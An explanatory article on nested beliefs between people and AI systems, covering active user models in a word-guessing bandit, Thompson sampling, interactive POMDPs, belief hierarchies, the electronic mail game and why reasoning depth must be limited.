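# Recursive reasoning between people and AI: nested beliefs, limits on depth, and the multi-armed bandit case

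## Background: a machine that models a person who is modelling the machine

Recursive reasoning between people and AI systems arises when each side's behaviour depends on a guess about how the other side models it. A person who uses a recommender or a search tool for a while forms some idea of how it responds to her, and she may begin to choose her answers for their effect on it. The system will misinterpret her answers unless it accounts for this, which requires a model of the person that includes her model of the system. The nesting can continue, since she may also learn that the system adjusts for her steering, and much of the research on the subject concerns how many layers are worth modelling.

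A word-guessing game shows the problem on a small scale. A person thinks of a target word, and a system with a fixed list of words asks about them one at a time: "Is this word relevant to the target?" The person answers yes or no, and the aim is to reach the target in as few questions as possible. Suppose the target is "violin" and the system first asks about "wood". One player judges each word on its own and says no, because wood has only a little to do with violins. Another player has noticed that the system asks about similar words after a yes and moves to different ones after a no. She also considers "wood" only weakly relevant, but she says yes because she expects the system to ask about wooden things next, including the violin.

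In *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems* (2018), Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues proposed a system that takes the second player into account. They had people play the game in the 2019 version of the work, *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*. In their numerical example, ten items stand in a row, with a low peak of relevance towards one end and a higher peak towards the other. The system first asks about the sixth item, and someone who simply rated the item's relevance would say yes only 6 per cent of the time. But the best answer for a person who looks one question ahead is yes, because it raises the chance that the next question lands near the higher peak.

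That yes is wrong as a rating but useful as a direction, provided the system can tell which it has received. In the passive user model, a person's answer is only a rating of the current item. In the active user model, she chooses her answers to steer what the system does next.

Steering can also go wrong when the user misunderstands the machine. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) include a simulation in which a machine looks for the highest point of an unknown function by asking a user to score points one at a time. Simulated users who understood the machine and adjusted their scores away from the truth to guide it brought it much closer to the best result than truthful scores did. Performance got worse when the simulated users misunderstood the machine.

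### What an answer is evidence of

A belief, in the technical sense, is a set of possibilities with a probability on each. Bayesian updating revises a belief by multiplying each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so they sum to one.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that only "violin" and "plank" remain as candidates, with equal probability, and the person says yes to "wood". Under a passive model, a yes might have probability 0.2 if the target is "violin" and 0.9 if it is "plank", so the system's belief in "violin" drops from 0.5 to 0.18. Under an active model, a person with "violin" in mind might say yes to steer the system, with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the belief drops only to 0.47. The results differ only because the two models make different assumptions about how the person chooses her answers.

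The standard model for acting over time on beliefs like these is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the available actions, the observations, the rewards and the states, which the agent cannot see directly. It also specifies how actions change the state and how likely each observation is in each state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) explains it with a well-known toy problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time.

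One growl on the left raises the player's belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so listening again, which scores −1, is better. A second growl on the left raises the belief to about 0.97 and the value of opening the door to about 6.7. A player who considers only the next move does better to open the door once that belief exceeds 0.9.

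The word game has the same structure as the tiger problem. The target is the hidden state, the questions are the actions and the answers are the observations. The observation rule in the tiger problem describes how well the listener hears, but in the word game it has to model a person. This is harder because a person, unlike the tiger, can choose a response based on what they expect the listener to do next.

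### Bandits and Thompson sampling

Planning in a full POMDP takes a lot of computation, and a system that will get perhaps fifteen or thirty answers from a person has little data for fitting a complex model. Many interactive systems therefore use a simpler model, the multi-armed bandit. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that the name comes from a gambler at a slot machine with several levers, or arms, each with its own unknown payout rate. The gambler can pull the arm that has paid best so far to earn money now, or try another that may turn out to be better. In the word game, each word is an arm, and its reward is its relevance to the target.

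Thompson sampling is one rule for striking this balance. At each step it draws one plausible set of rewards from the current belief and picks the arm that is best under that draw. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. The first has paid out 600 times in 1,000 pulls, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A rule that always picks the arm with the best average would probably never switch from the first. Thompson sampling picks the first arm with probability about 0.82, the third with probability about 0.18, and the second almost never. Each figure is the probability, given the record so far, that the arm is the best. The third arm still gets tried because little is known about it, while the second is almost certainly worse than the first.

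William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 as a way to decide which treatment to give the next patient in a medical trial. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes it as a heuristic that stayed obscure for the rest of the century and is now used in online advertising and recommendation.

Two details of the bandit that Peltola and colleagues use matter for steering. First, in the simplest bandits, pulling one arm gives no information about the others, but here each word has a feature vector, a list of numbers that places it near words of similar use, and the system learns how much each feature counts. A yes to "wood" therefore raises the estimates for words near it, which lets the second player steer the system through her answers. Second, they distinguish the reward, which is how relevant the word really is, from the answer the person types. The system never observes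 the reward, and the standard bandit and a passive user model both treat the answer as equal to it.

### Theory of mind and its orders

Psychologists call what the second player does theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the phrase when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to make predictions.

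Attributions can nest, and the order of a theory of mind is the number of nested attributions. "She believes X" is first order, and "She believes that I believe X" is second order. Premack and Woodruff gave the example "Mary knows that John thinks he will win" and remarked, without citing an experiment, that about four such steps make people uncomfortable.

Some researchers use the term "mutual theory of mind" for cases where a person and an AI model each other at the same time. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) defines it as each holding a theory of the other's mind and revising it from the other's feedback. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports an argument from this line of work that one-way, first-order models are not enough and that machines need at least second-order models.

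A machine in the word game would go straight from zeroth order to second because the person already knows her own target, and what the machine lacks is a model of how she pictures it. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) applied similar reasoning in *What Do You Think I Think?*, where people taught a machine a rule for sorting cards. Their zeroth-order learner kept only a belief about the rule. Their second-order learner also tracked what the teacher thought the machine had learned. They left out a first-order learner, which would have tracked what the teacher believed the rule to be, because the teacher always knows the rule and the extra belief would add nothing.

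### Four kinds of user model

*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorts systems' models of their users into four kinds, according to how much agency each model attributes to the user.

The first kind of model is fixed, meaning that a designer specifies in advance how people behave and the system does not revise this during use. Such a model can be elaborate (a full cognitive architecture, or a simulated user trained beforehand), but it has few ways to handle differences between people.

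The second kind of model is passive but learned. The system learns a person's interests from her responses and does not assume that she plans anything. Ordinary bandits use this kind of model, as does collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. The player who rates each word as it comes fits this model well.

In the third kind, the person plans, but the system she plans around does not change. A shopper might click "Garden" on a shop's website because the outdoor lamps are listed there. The menus are fixed, so an observer who knows them can work out what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from how it acts, belongs to this group. Çelikok and colleagues point out that this inference is ill-posed unless the observer also knows how the agent plans. For example, the observer learns nothing about lamps from a click on "Garden" if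 the shopper is browsing at random.

The fourth kind adds that the system adapts to the person and that she plans with this in mind. Her model of the system includes the way it learns, so the system's model of her has to include that too. A system needs this kind of model to represent the player who says yes to "wood". Çelikok and colleagues judged in 2019 that most existing user models were of the first two kinds. They expected the other two to matter for the next generation of systems, but said the right choice depends on the application.

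They label the four kinds L1 to L4. The labels rank agency and do not count nested attributions, so an L4 model need not be four layers deep. The L4 model in the word game, for example, has two layers.

### Counting the levels

The literature numbers the same agents in several ways, which are easy to mix up. If we count attributions of belief, a bandit that treats answers as data is zeroth order. A person who plans around that bandit is first order, because she attributes to it a belief about what her "yes" means. A bandit that models that person is second order. Even the passive bandit could be said to attribute to the person an interest in certain words, but here we count only attributed beliefs, not wants. Callaghan and colleagues number the agents the same way.

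Work on assistance games counts levels from a different starting point. An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a person knows the goal and a machine must infer it while helping. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, begin with a literal person, H0, who acts for her goal without considering the machine. R1 is the machine that expects H0, H2 is the person who anticipates R1, and R3 is the machine that expects H2. Numbering the literal person makes every later agent's number one higher than it would otherwise be.

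Peltola and colleagues assign lower level numbers in an appendix that relates their model to the interactive POMDP (a POMDP whose hidden state includes a model of another agent). There, an agent that treats the other party as part of its environment is at level 0, even if it plans cleverly. The person who steers the bandit treats it as part of an environment with known dynamics, so she is at level 0 and the machine that models her is at level 1. The person who only rates words is a "sub-intentional" model, below level 0.

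| Agent in the word game | Order | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Peltola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who rates each word as it comes | not counted | H0 | sub-intentional |
| Bandit that treats answers as data | zeroth | R1 | not numbered |
| Person who plans around that bandit | first | H2 | level 0 |
| Bandit that models that person | second | R3 | level 1 |

The same machine can thus be labelled second order, R3 or level 1 in different papers, and a result about "level-1 agents" in one paper may concern something quite different from a result about "R1" in another.

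### Origins

Game theorists studied nested beliefs before psychologists and AI researchers did. John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967) showed how to analyse games whose players are unsure of the payoffs, the available strategies and what the other players know. Premack and Woodruff's 1978 paper on chimpanzees started the work in psychology. In AI, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces early models of "I believe that you believe that I believe" to work by Yorick Wilks and Afzal Ballim in 1986 and by Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and colleagues in 1991. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi combined these lines of research in 2005 in the interactive POMDP, which is general but takes a great deal of computation. A group in Helsinki developed the bandit version. Peltola presented it in 2018 at a workshop on learning by instruction,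 and the group published a fuller treatment, with ten human players, the following year.

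## Nested beliefs as mathematics: belief hierarchies and interactive POMDPs

The person who says yes to "wood" has a belief about the system's belief, and the system needs a belief about hers to interpret the answer. Continuing this way gives an infinite list of beliefs. Game theorists worked out how to represent the whole list as one object, called a player's type. The interactive POMDP uses the same object but cuts the list off at a finite depth.

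### Types

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. A person gets a private hint about which door it is, and the hint is right 85 per cent of the time. A machine gets no hint, but it has the correct figure for how reliable her hint is, and it will see which door she picks.

Before she picks, the machine assigns probability 0.5 to the left door. It also has a belief about her belief. It thinks her hint was equally likely to have pointed left, in which case she assigns 0.85 to the left door, or right, in which case she assigns it 0.15. She has a belief about the machine's belief (she is sure that it is 0.5), the machine has a belief about that, and so on.

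Let Θ be the set of facts in question, here the two doors, and Δ(Θ) the set of all probability distributions over Θ. A player's first belief is a member of Δ(Θ). The second is a distribution over pairs of a fact and a first belief of the other player, so it is a member of Δ(Θ × Δ(Θ)). The third is a distribution over triples of a fact, the other player's first belief and the other player's second belief. Game theorists call a belief about the facts alone "first-order", whereas in theory of mind it is "zeroth-order", so the game theorists' numbers are one higher.

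Harsanyi proposed describing each player by a type, where each type is a single probability distribution over the facts and the other player's types. Siniscalchi (2007) says in *Epistemic Game Theory* that the strength of this idea is how easily it represents Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs about Ann's beliefs. The game with the doors needs only three types.

| Type | Belief about the prize and the other player's type |
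|---|---|
| Machine | 0.425: prize left, her hint left; 0.075: prize left, her hint right; 0.075: prize right, her hint left; 0.425: prize right, her hint right |
| Person whose hint was left | 0.85: prize left, machine as above; 0.15: prize right, machine as above |
| Person whose hint was right | 0.15: prize left, machine as above; 0.85: prize right, machine as above |

We look up the rows for her two types to find what the machine believes about her belief. We then go from those rows back to the first to find what it believes she believes about its own belief. Every entry points to another row, so the lookups can go on forever even though the table has only three rows. A single ordinary belief can also have endlessly many consequences. *Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) gives the example of someone who believes, for every number n above zero, that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly n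 times, all because they believe that nobody has ever seen him.

A small table builds in strong assumptions, such as the machine's certainty here that she knows it had no hint. We could add a second type of machine that may have overheard something, but the new table would also build in assumptions. This raises the question of whether some chains of belief cannot be represented in any table.

Mertens and Zamir answered this in 1985 by constructing a space of all types, in which, as Epstein and Wang summarise it, each player's type amounts to a joint belief about the state of nature and the opponents' types. Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, gave a more elementary construction, and Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, sets out its steps:

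1. Start with all endless chains of beliefs, including nonsensical ones.
2. Keep only the coherent chains, in which each belief agrees with the one before it. The machine's belief about pairs puts 0.425 + 0.075 on the left door, which matches the 0.5 in its belief about the prize alone.
3. Apply a theorem of Kolmogorov's, by which a coherent sequence of distributions over more and more things fixes exactly one distribution over all of them together. A coherent chain therefore amounts to one belief about the facts and the other player's whole chain.
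4. Require each player to be certain that the other's chain is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

The remaining set of types, T\*, matches Δ(Θ × T\*) exactly, meaning that each type is a belief about the facts and the other player's type, and each such belief is a type. This set contains any smaller table, including the one for the doors.

The result depends on technical conditions on the space of facts, which a list of doors or words meets. Heifetz and Samet proved that a space of all types exists even without those conditions, but also found that coherent chains do not always describe types in that setting. Types can also represent players who stop reasoning at a finite depth. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends Mertens and Zamir's result to chains of any depth, including finite ones.

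Harsanyi's analysis of games also requires that chance draw the players' types from a distribution that is common knowledge among them. Albrecht and Stone call this elegant for working out equilibria but impractical for designing an agent that will meet unknown others. For example, the designer of a recommender cannot assume that the recommender and each new user agree on how often each type of user occurs.

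### The interactive POMDP

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi drop the shared starting point and describe the situation as one agent sees it. Their interactive POMDP has six parts, ⟨IS, A, T, Ω, O, R⟩:

- IS is the set of interactive states. Each is a pair of a physical state and a model of the other agent, so IS = S × M.
- A is the set of joint actions, with one action from each agent.
- T gives the probability of each next physical state, given the current one and both actions.
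- Ω is the set of observations the agent can make.
- O gives the probability of each observation, given the new physical state and both actions.
- R gives the agent's reward, which depends on the interactive state and both actions.

An ordinary POMDP has the same parts, but its states are only physical and its actions are only the agent's own. T and O leave out the other agent's model because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly change or observe another's model. The assumption still allows steering, as when the person who says yes to "wood" changes the system's belief by giving it something to observe.

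M contains two kinds of models. An intentional model treats the other agent as rational and consists of a belief and a frame. The frame is everything else that determines the agent's best action: what it can do and observe, how the world responds, what it wants, and how it weighs rewards over time. Two people who heard the same hint but want different things have the same belief but different frames. The belief and frame together form a type in Harsanyi's sense.

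A subintentional model predicts the other agent's actions without ascribing beliefs or desires to it. The model is a rule that takes what the agent has observed and returns a probability for each of its actions. The simplest is the no-information model, which assigns every action the same probability. Another is fictitious play, which estimates the probabilities from the agent's past actions, assuming that the agent draws them from a fixed distribution.

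An intentional model contains a belief that may itself be about models, so the definition so far allows endless nesting. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build a finite version from the bottom up. At level 0, an interactive state is only a physical state (IS₀ = S), and the agent solves an ordinary POMDP, treating other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and the other agent's level-0 model (IS₁ = S × M₀), a level-2 agent has beliefs about the physical state and the other's level-1 model (IS₂ = S × M₁), and so on. Their construction also lets an agent consider models from any lower level, as well as subintentional models.

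Nested beliefs quickly become complicated as levels are added. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) describe them for the tiger problem. A level-0 belief is a single probability, such as 0.7 that the tiger is behind the left door. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves, one for each door, and each curve gives the likelihood of every level-0 belief the other player might hold. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves, and it need not have a finite description.

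### The belief update

Call the agent with the model "the machine" and the agent it models "the person", and suppose that the machine already has her frame right, so that only her belief is uncertain. Let b(s, c) be the machine's probability that the physical state is s and her belief is c. The machine takes action a and observes o. Its new belief is

b′(s′, c′) = α Σ b(s, c) · Pr(x | c) · T(s′ | s, a, x) · O(o | s′, a, x) · Q(y | s′, a, x) · 1{c′ = U(c, x, y)}

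The sum runs over every earlier state s and belief c, every action x she might have taken, and every observation y she might have made. The constant α is the usual normalizing constant.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through the update in a two-player tiger game. Each player can listen or open a door, and if either opens one, the tiger moves to a random door. Players hear growls, which are 85 per cent accurate about where the tiger is, and creaks, which are 90 per cent accurate about whether the other player opened a door. Suppose the machine has no idea where the tiger is, is sure that the person starts with no idea either, so c = 0.5, and chooses to listen.

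Pr(x | c) is the probability that she takes action x when her belief is c. The machine finds this probability by solving her decision problem from her point of view. At c = 0.5 her best action is to listen, so listening has probability 1.

**What happens to the world.** T gives the effect of both actions. Both players listened, so the tiger stays where it was.

**What she observes and how she changes her mind.** The machine does not hear what she hears, so it considers each growl she might have heard. Q is the probability that she hears y, and U is her belief update, which the machine simulates. A growl on the left moves her belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, and a growl on the right moves it to 0.15. The last factor in the formula equals 1 when her update leads from c to c′, and 0 otherwise. If the tiger is on the left, she hears it on the left 85 per cent of the time,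 so the machine's 0.5 for "tiger left" splits into 0.425 (she is now at 0.85) and 0.075 (she is now at 0.15). The 0.5 for "tiger right" splits into 0.075 (she is now at 0.85) and 0.425 (she is now at 0.15). These four numbers appear in the machine's row of the table of types.

**What the machine observes.** O is the ordinary observation rule. If the machine hears a growl on the left and no creak, it multiplies the "left" entries by 0.85 and the "right" entries by 0.15, then rescales. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. Its belief that she leans left also rises, from 0.5 to 0.745, because if the tiger is on the left, she probably heard a growl there too.

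This lets the machine predict her next move. An ordinary POMDP can only treat the other player as fixed noise. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's game, that means assuming the other player always opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. With the nested model, in a three-step game where the agent starts without knowing the other's belief, the agent predicts after one round that the other will listen with probability 0.966. A creak also becomes informative, because it suggests that the tiger has just moved, so the agent should discard the growls it heard before.

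When the machine models the person as an interactive POMDP, U contains a prediction of the machine's actions and an update of the machine's belief, one level further down. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz describe how each update calls the next until level 0, where an ordinary POMDP update ends the recursion. If the model is subintentional, the machine adds y to the list of the person's observations and uses the model's rule to predict her next action. Computation grows quickly with the level, and for most problems only approximate solutions are practical.

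For each action it could take, the machine averages its reward over the actions she might take and adds the discounted value of the beliefs it may have afterwards. It then picks the action with the highest total. It needs no record of earlier rounds, because its current belief about the tiger and about her sums up everything relevant it has observed.

Pr(x | c) fits people badly because it divides the probability equally among a person's best actions and gives zero to all others, so an intentional model doesn't allow for mistakes. If a real person makes one, the update rules out every type for which her action was not optimal, including the true one. Keeping a no-information model in M ensures that at least one model remains possible, but the machine then has to decide how much weight to give it.

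### What one choice tells the machine

In the example with the prize and the two doors, there is only one round and the prize does not move, so the formula reduces to Bayesian updating. After seeing the person choose left, the machine updates its beliefs using Pr(x | c), its model of how she chooses.

| Machine's model of the person | Chance she picks left if the prize is left | Chance she picks left if the prize is right | Machine's belief in left |
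|---|---|---|---|
| She follows her hint | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| There is an even chance that she chose at random | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| She expects the machine to copy her and wants to mislead it | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The 0.675 in the middle row is the average of 0.85, for a person who follows her hint, and 0.5, for one who chooses at random. In the last row she picks the door her hint pointed away from, so she is wrong 85 per cent of the time.

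In an interactive POMDP, the person who follows her hint is a level-0 intentional model, and the person who chooses at random is a subintentional model. The person who misleads has a different frame, because she wants the machine to fail, and she also has a belief about the machine. Her level depends on why she thinks the machine copies, although her choice is the same either way. If she thinks of the machine as a device that simply copies, she is at level 1. If she thinks it copies because it believes she is following her hint, then her model of the machine is at level 1 and she is at level 2.

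The machine would benefit from learning which kind of person it has met, but her choice is no evidence about that. Someone who follows her hint picks left with probability 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5, because the prize is equally likely to be behind either door. Someone who chooses at random also picks left with probability 0.5, so the machine's even odds between the two models stay even. Watching more rounds does not help if the machine sees only her choices, since both kinds of people, as well as someone who misleads, produce sequences that look like coin tosses. The shopper's click on "Garden" raised the same difficulty.

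The machine needs to find out where the prize was. After she picks left, its belief is spread over four interactive states:

| | Prize left | Prize right |
|---|---|---|
| She followed her hint | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| She chose at random | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each row still adds up to 0.5. But if the door then opens and the prize is on the left, only the left-hand column remains possible, and the probability that she followed her hint becomes 0.425 / 0.675, or about 0.63. After five rounds, it would be about 0.93 if she was right each time. The formalism keeps one belief over pairs because two separate beliefs, one about the prize and one about the person, would lose the connection between them, and the machine could not learn about her from the prize.

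In the word game, the machine sees only her answers, not how relevant each word really is, so its initial weights on the different models of her matter a good deal. The interactive POMDP does not supply these weights, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list how to choose them among their open problems.

### Common knowledge and the electronic mail game

Whether a model with enough levels is as good as one with infinitely many depends on what the levels represent.

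Lederman defines mutual knowledge in levels. People have it at level 1 if they all know something, at level 2 if they all know that they all know it, and so on. They have common knowledge if this holds at every level. He borrows an example from Daniel Greco in which each student in a class writes down the name of a US state, and all of them win $10 if the names match (the state they are in does not count). If the professor first tells the class that she grew up in Maine, they will probably all write "Maine". If she whispers it to each student and says that she is telling nobody else, every student knows it, but none has a reason to expect the others to write it. She could add a level by whispering to each student that she has told everyone but that only this student knows she has done so. She could keep adding levels this way, but each version seems to fall short of the announcement.

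The announcement is a single event that includes everybody in the room noticing it. All the levels follow from that event, much as they follow from a table of types, so nobody has to think through infinitely many of them.

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) constructs a case in which any finite number of levels helps the players no more than having none. In the variant that Lederman presents, two players each choose A or B. A always yields 0. B yields 1 if both choose it and conditions are good, and −2 otherwise. A fair coin decides whether conditions are good, and only one player, Row, sees the result. If conditions are good, Row's computer sends a message to the other player, Column. The two computers then automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, until one fails to arrive. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent.

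Suppose each message fails with probability 0.1. If Row sees that conditions are bad, he chooses A. If Column receives nothing, bad conditions are ten times as likely as a failed message, so she chooses A too. Now suppose Row's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Row knows that conditions are good. Either his message failed (probability 0.1) or it arrived and the reply failed (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). So the chance that Column heard nothing, and will choose A, is about 0.53. Choosing B then gives him an expected payoff of at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or about −0.58, so he chooses A.

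Column is in the same position if she received Row's message but nothing after it. It is slightly more likely that her confirmation failed than that Row's next message did, and if hers failed, Row chooses A by the previous step of the argument. The same reasoning applies for any number of messages. Even after seventeen messages, when the players know that conditions are good, know that they both know it, and so on through many levels, they still choose A.

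Oyama writes this game as a table of types, where a player's type is the message count. A Row player of type 5 assigns a probability of about 0.53 to Column being type 4 and the rest to Column being type 5. The whole chain of beliefs about beliefs follows from that rule.

Most people find the conclusion hard to accept, and it depends on details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* reports a result by Monderer and Samet that coordination becomes possible again if the computers send no replies. With a single message, Row expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from choosing B, as long as Column chooses B whenever the message arrives. Replies give the players more knowledge but make that outcome impossible. Lederman notes that a known limit on the number of messages also restores coordination, and that real communication always has such a limit. Monderer and Samet proposed replacing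 knowledge with common p-belief, in which everyone assigns a fact a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. For suitable values of p, players can reach common p-belief after finitely many messages and coordinate.

The argument also assumes that the players are certain of each other's rationality at every level. They reason about each other without limit, even though their knowledge of the coin is finite. Agents in a finitely nested interactive POMDP stop reasoning at a fixed level. Suppose that a level-0 player chooses B as soon as she knows that conditions are good, which is her best choice if she thinks the other player will choose B with probability above two thirds. A level-1 Row still chooses A after one message, since Column may not have received it. After two messages he knows that she did, and he chooses B. Each further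 level raises the number of messages he needs by at most one, so players of any fixed level coordinate on B once enough messages have gone through. If the level-0 player instead expects A and B to be equally likely, she chooses A, and so does everyone above her. The outcome therefore depends on the level-0 model, however many levels are added.

Lederman suggests that the example may count against assuming common certainty about rationality, since that assumption yields a prediction few people believe. This seems the more useful lesson for a machine dealing with people, because a machine that assumed endless mutual reasoning would choose A after seventeen confirmations and be wrong about most of the people it met.

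### Best responses without equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. An agent in an interactive POMDP responds to what it believes the other will do, and that belief may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can yield or press on. Each gets 3 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 4. Pressing on is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to yield. If both players think this, both press on and get 0. Each acted rationally given her belief, but would have yielded if she had known what the other believed.

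If two players have common knowledge of the game, of their rationality and of their beliefs about each other's choices, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. But this does not explain how players would come to have such knowledge, and a system fifteen questions into its first session with someone clearly lacks it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also object to using equilibrium as a guide to action because a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and because an equilibrium does not specify how to respond to someone who departs from it.

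Their alternative, finite recursion, is awkward too. Each agent assumes that it reasons more deeply than the other, as Albrecht and Stone point out, but when two such agents meet, at most one of them is right.

When the person wants to mislead the machine, the reasoning goes in a cycle. If she follows her hint, the machine should copy her. If she expects to be copied, she should pick the other door, and if the machine expects that, it should pick the door she did not. Then she should go back to following her hint. With each round, the machine's belief after seeing her choose left switches between 0.85 and 0.15. In equilibrium, she reverses her hint half the time, so her choice gives the machine no information and its belief stays at 0.5. The machine copies her half the time. A finitely nested machine instead reaches a confident answer, and whether that answer is left or right depends on the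 level at which its designer stopped.

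## Why depth has to be limited: computability, computing time and data

A machine has to choose a finite number of levels, because no program can carry out endless nesting exactly. Each extra level can also multiply the computing time, and a short session gives too little evidence to tell deep models apart. Computability rules out only infinite depth, but computing time and data can already be a problem at level 2.

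### Computability

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose left or right. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs, and each predicts the other by running a copy of its code. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever, so neither ever chooses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini reasons about what his opponent thinks he thinks to work out which of two cups contains poison.

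No program, however good its method, can correctly predict the move of every other program. For any predictor, we can write an opponent that runs the predictor on its own code and then makes the opposite move. The same kind of argument proves that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out this similarity and conclude that agents with infinitely nested beliefs are not computable, although a program can approximate their choices more and more closely.

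This limit applies when the nesting has no end, or when two equally capable agents must each predict the other perfectly. It does not affect a bandit that models the person steering it if that person assumes it is a simple bandit that models nobody, because the recursion stops there. The limit also gives no reason to prefer level 2 to level 3 or level 30.

Even at finite depth, exact beliefs can't always be computed in full. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz proved that a computable belief at level 2 or above always fails to assign a probability to some of the beliefs the other agent might hold, because level-1 beliefs are curves that can take any shape. Designers avoid this problem by listing a finite number of candidate models, but a real person may match none of them.

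### The grain of truth problem

Under Bayesian updating, a possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A player can therefore be sure of learning to predict another only if her starting belief gives some probability, however small, to what the other player actually does. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. In 1993 they proved that if every player in an endlessly repeated game meets it and responds best to her beliefs, the players eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium. Two level-2 agents playing each other don't meet the condition, because each considers only opponents at lower levels.

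A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other. So it is hard to find a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

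Leike and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about the behaviour of programs. A query consists of a program, an input and a threshold p. The oracle returns 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. The program in the query may itself use the oracle, so the contrary opponent can still be written as a program that queries whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then outputs the less likely one. Any fixed answer to that query would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold, which here is 1/2. If the oracle returns 1 half the time, the program also outputs 1 half the time, so the answer is consistent.

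The set of strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out contains every ordinary computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set. Agents with the same access to the oracle can therefore give each other's strategies positive probability.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one of them is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answers, without showing how close it is. At stage k, their procedure assigns tentative answers to the first k queries and checks them by running each program for k steps. If it cannot extend the answers consistently, it goes back and changes earlier ones. It changes each answer only finitely many times, but nobody can tell whether a given change was the last.

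Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. They show that Bayesian players who know which repeated game they are playing come close to a Nash equilibrium. John Nachbar's earlier impossibility proofs assumed that for every randomised strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that only picks moves to which the randomised one gives appreciable probability. The new set contains randomised strategies with no such deterministic counterpart.

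Players who do not know the game need Thompson sampling, the rule from the bandit problem. Leike and colleagues use matching pennies to show why. One player repeats "left, left, right" forever and wins two thirds of the time, while the other always plays left. Either could do better by changing, but each may have started nearly certain that any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever. A Bayesian player with that belief never tests it, whereas a player using Thompson sampling tries enough alternatives to find out whether it is true.

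These results prove that equally capable agents can hold consistent beliefs about each other, which the infinite regress had seemed to rule out. They are of little direct use in a session with a person, because the players converge only as the number of rounds goes to infinity and must all share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for humans, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related construction for agents that must predict a world containing themselves. In that construction, the oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictor.

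### Computing time

Finite nesting is computable but can be very slow. If a machine considers ten candidate models of the person, each with ten models of the machine, each with ten models of the person, it must update the nested beliefs in 1,000 models at the lowest level at every step. A fourth level would raise the number to 10,000. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that, in general, the problem takes about as much computation as solving M^l ordinary POMDPs, for M models at each of l levels.

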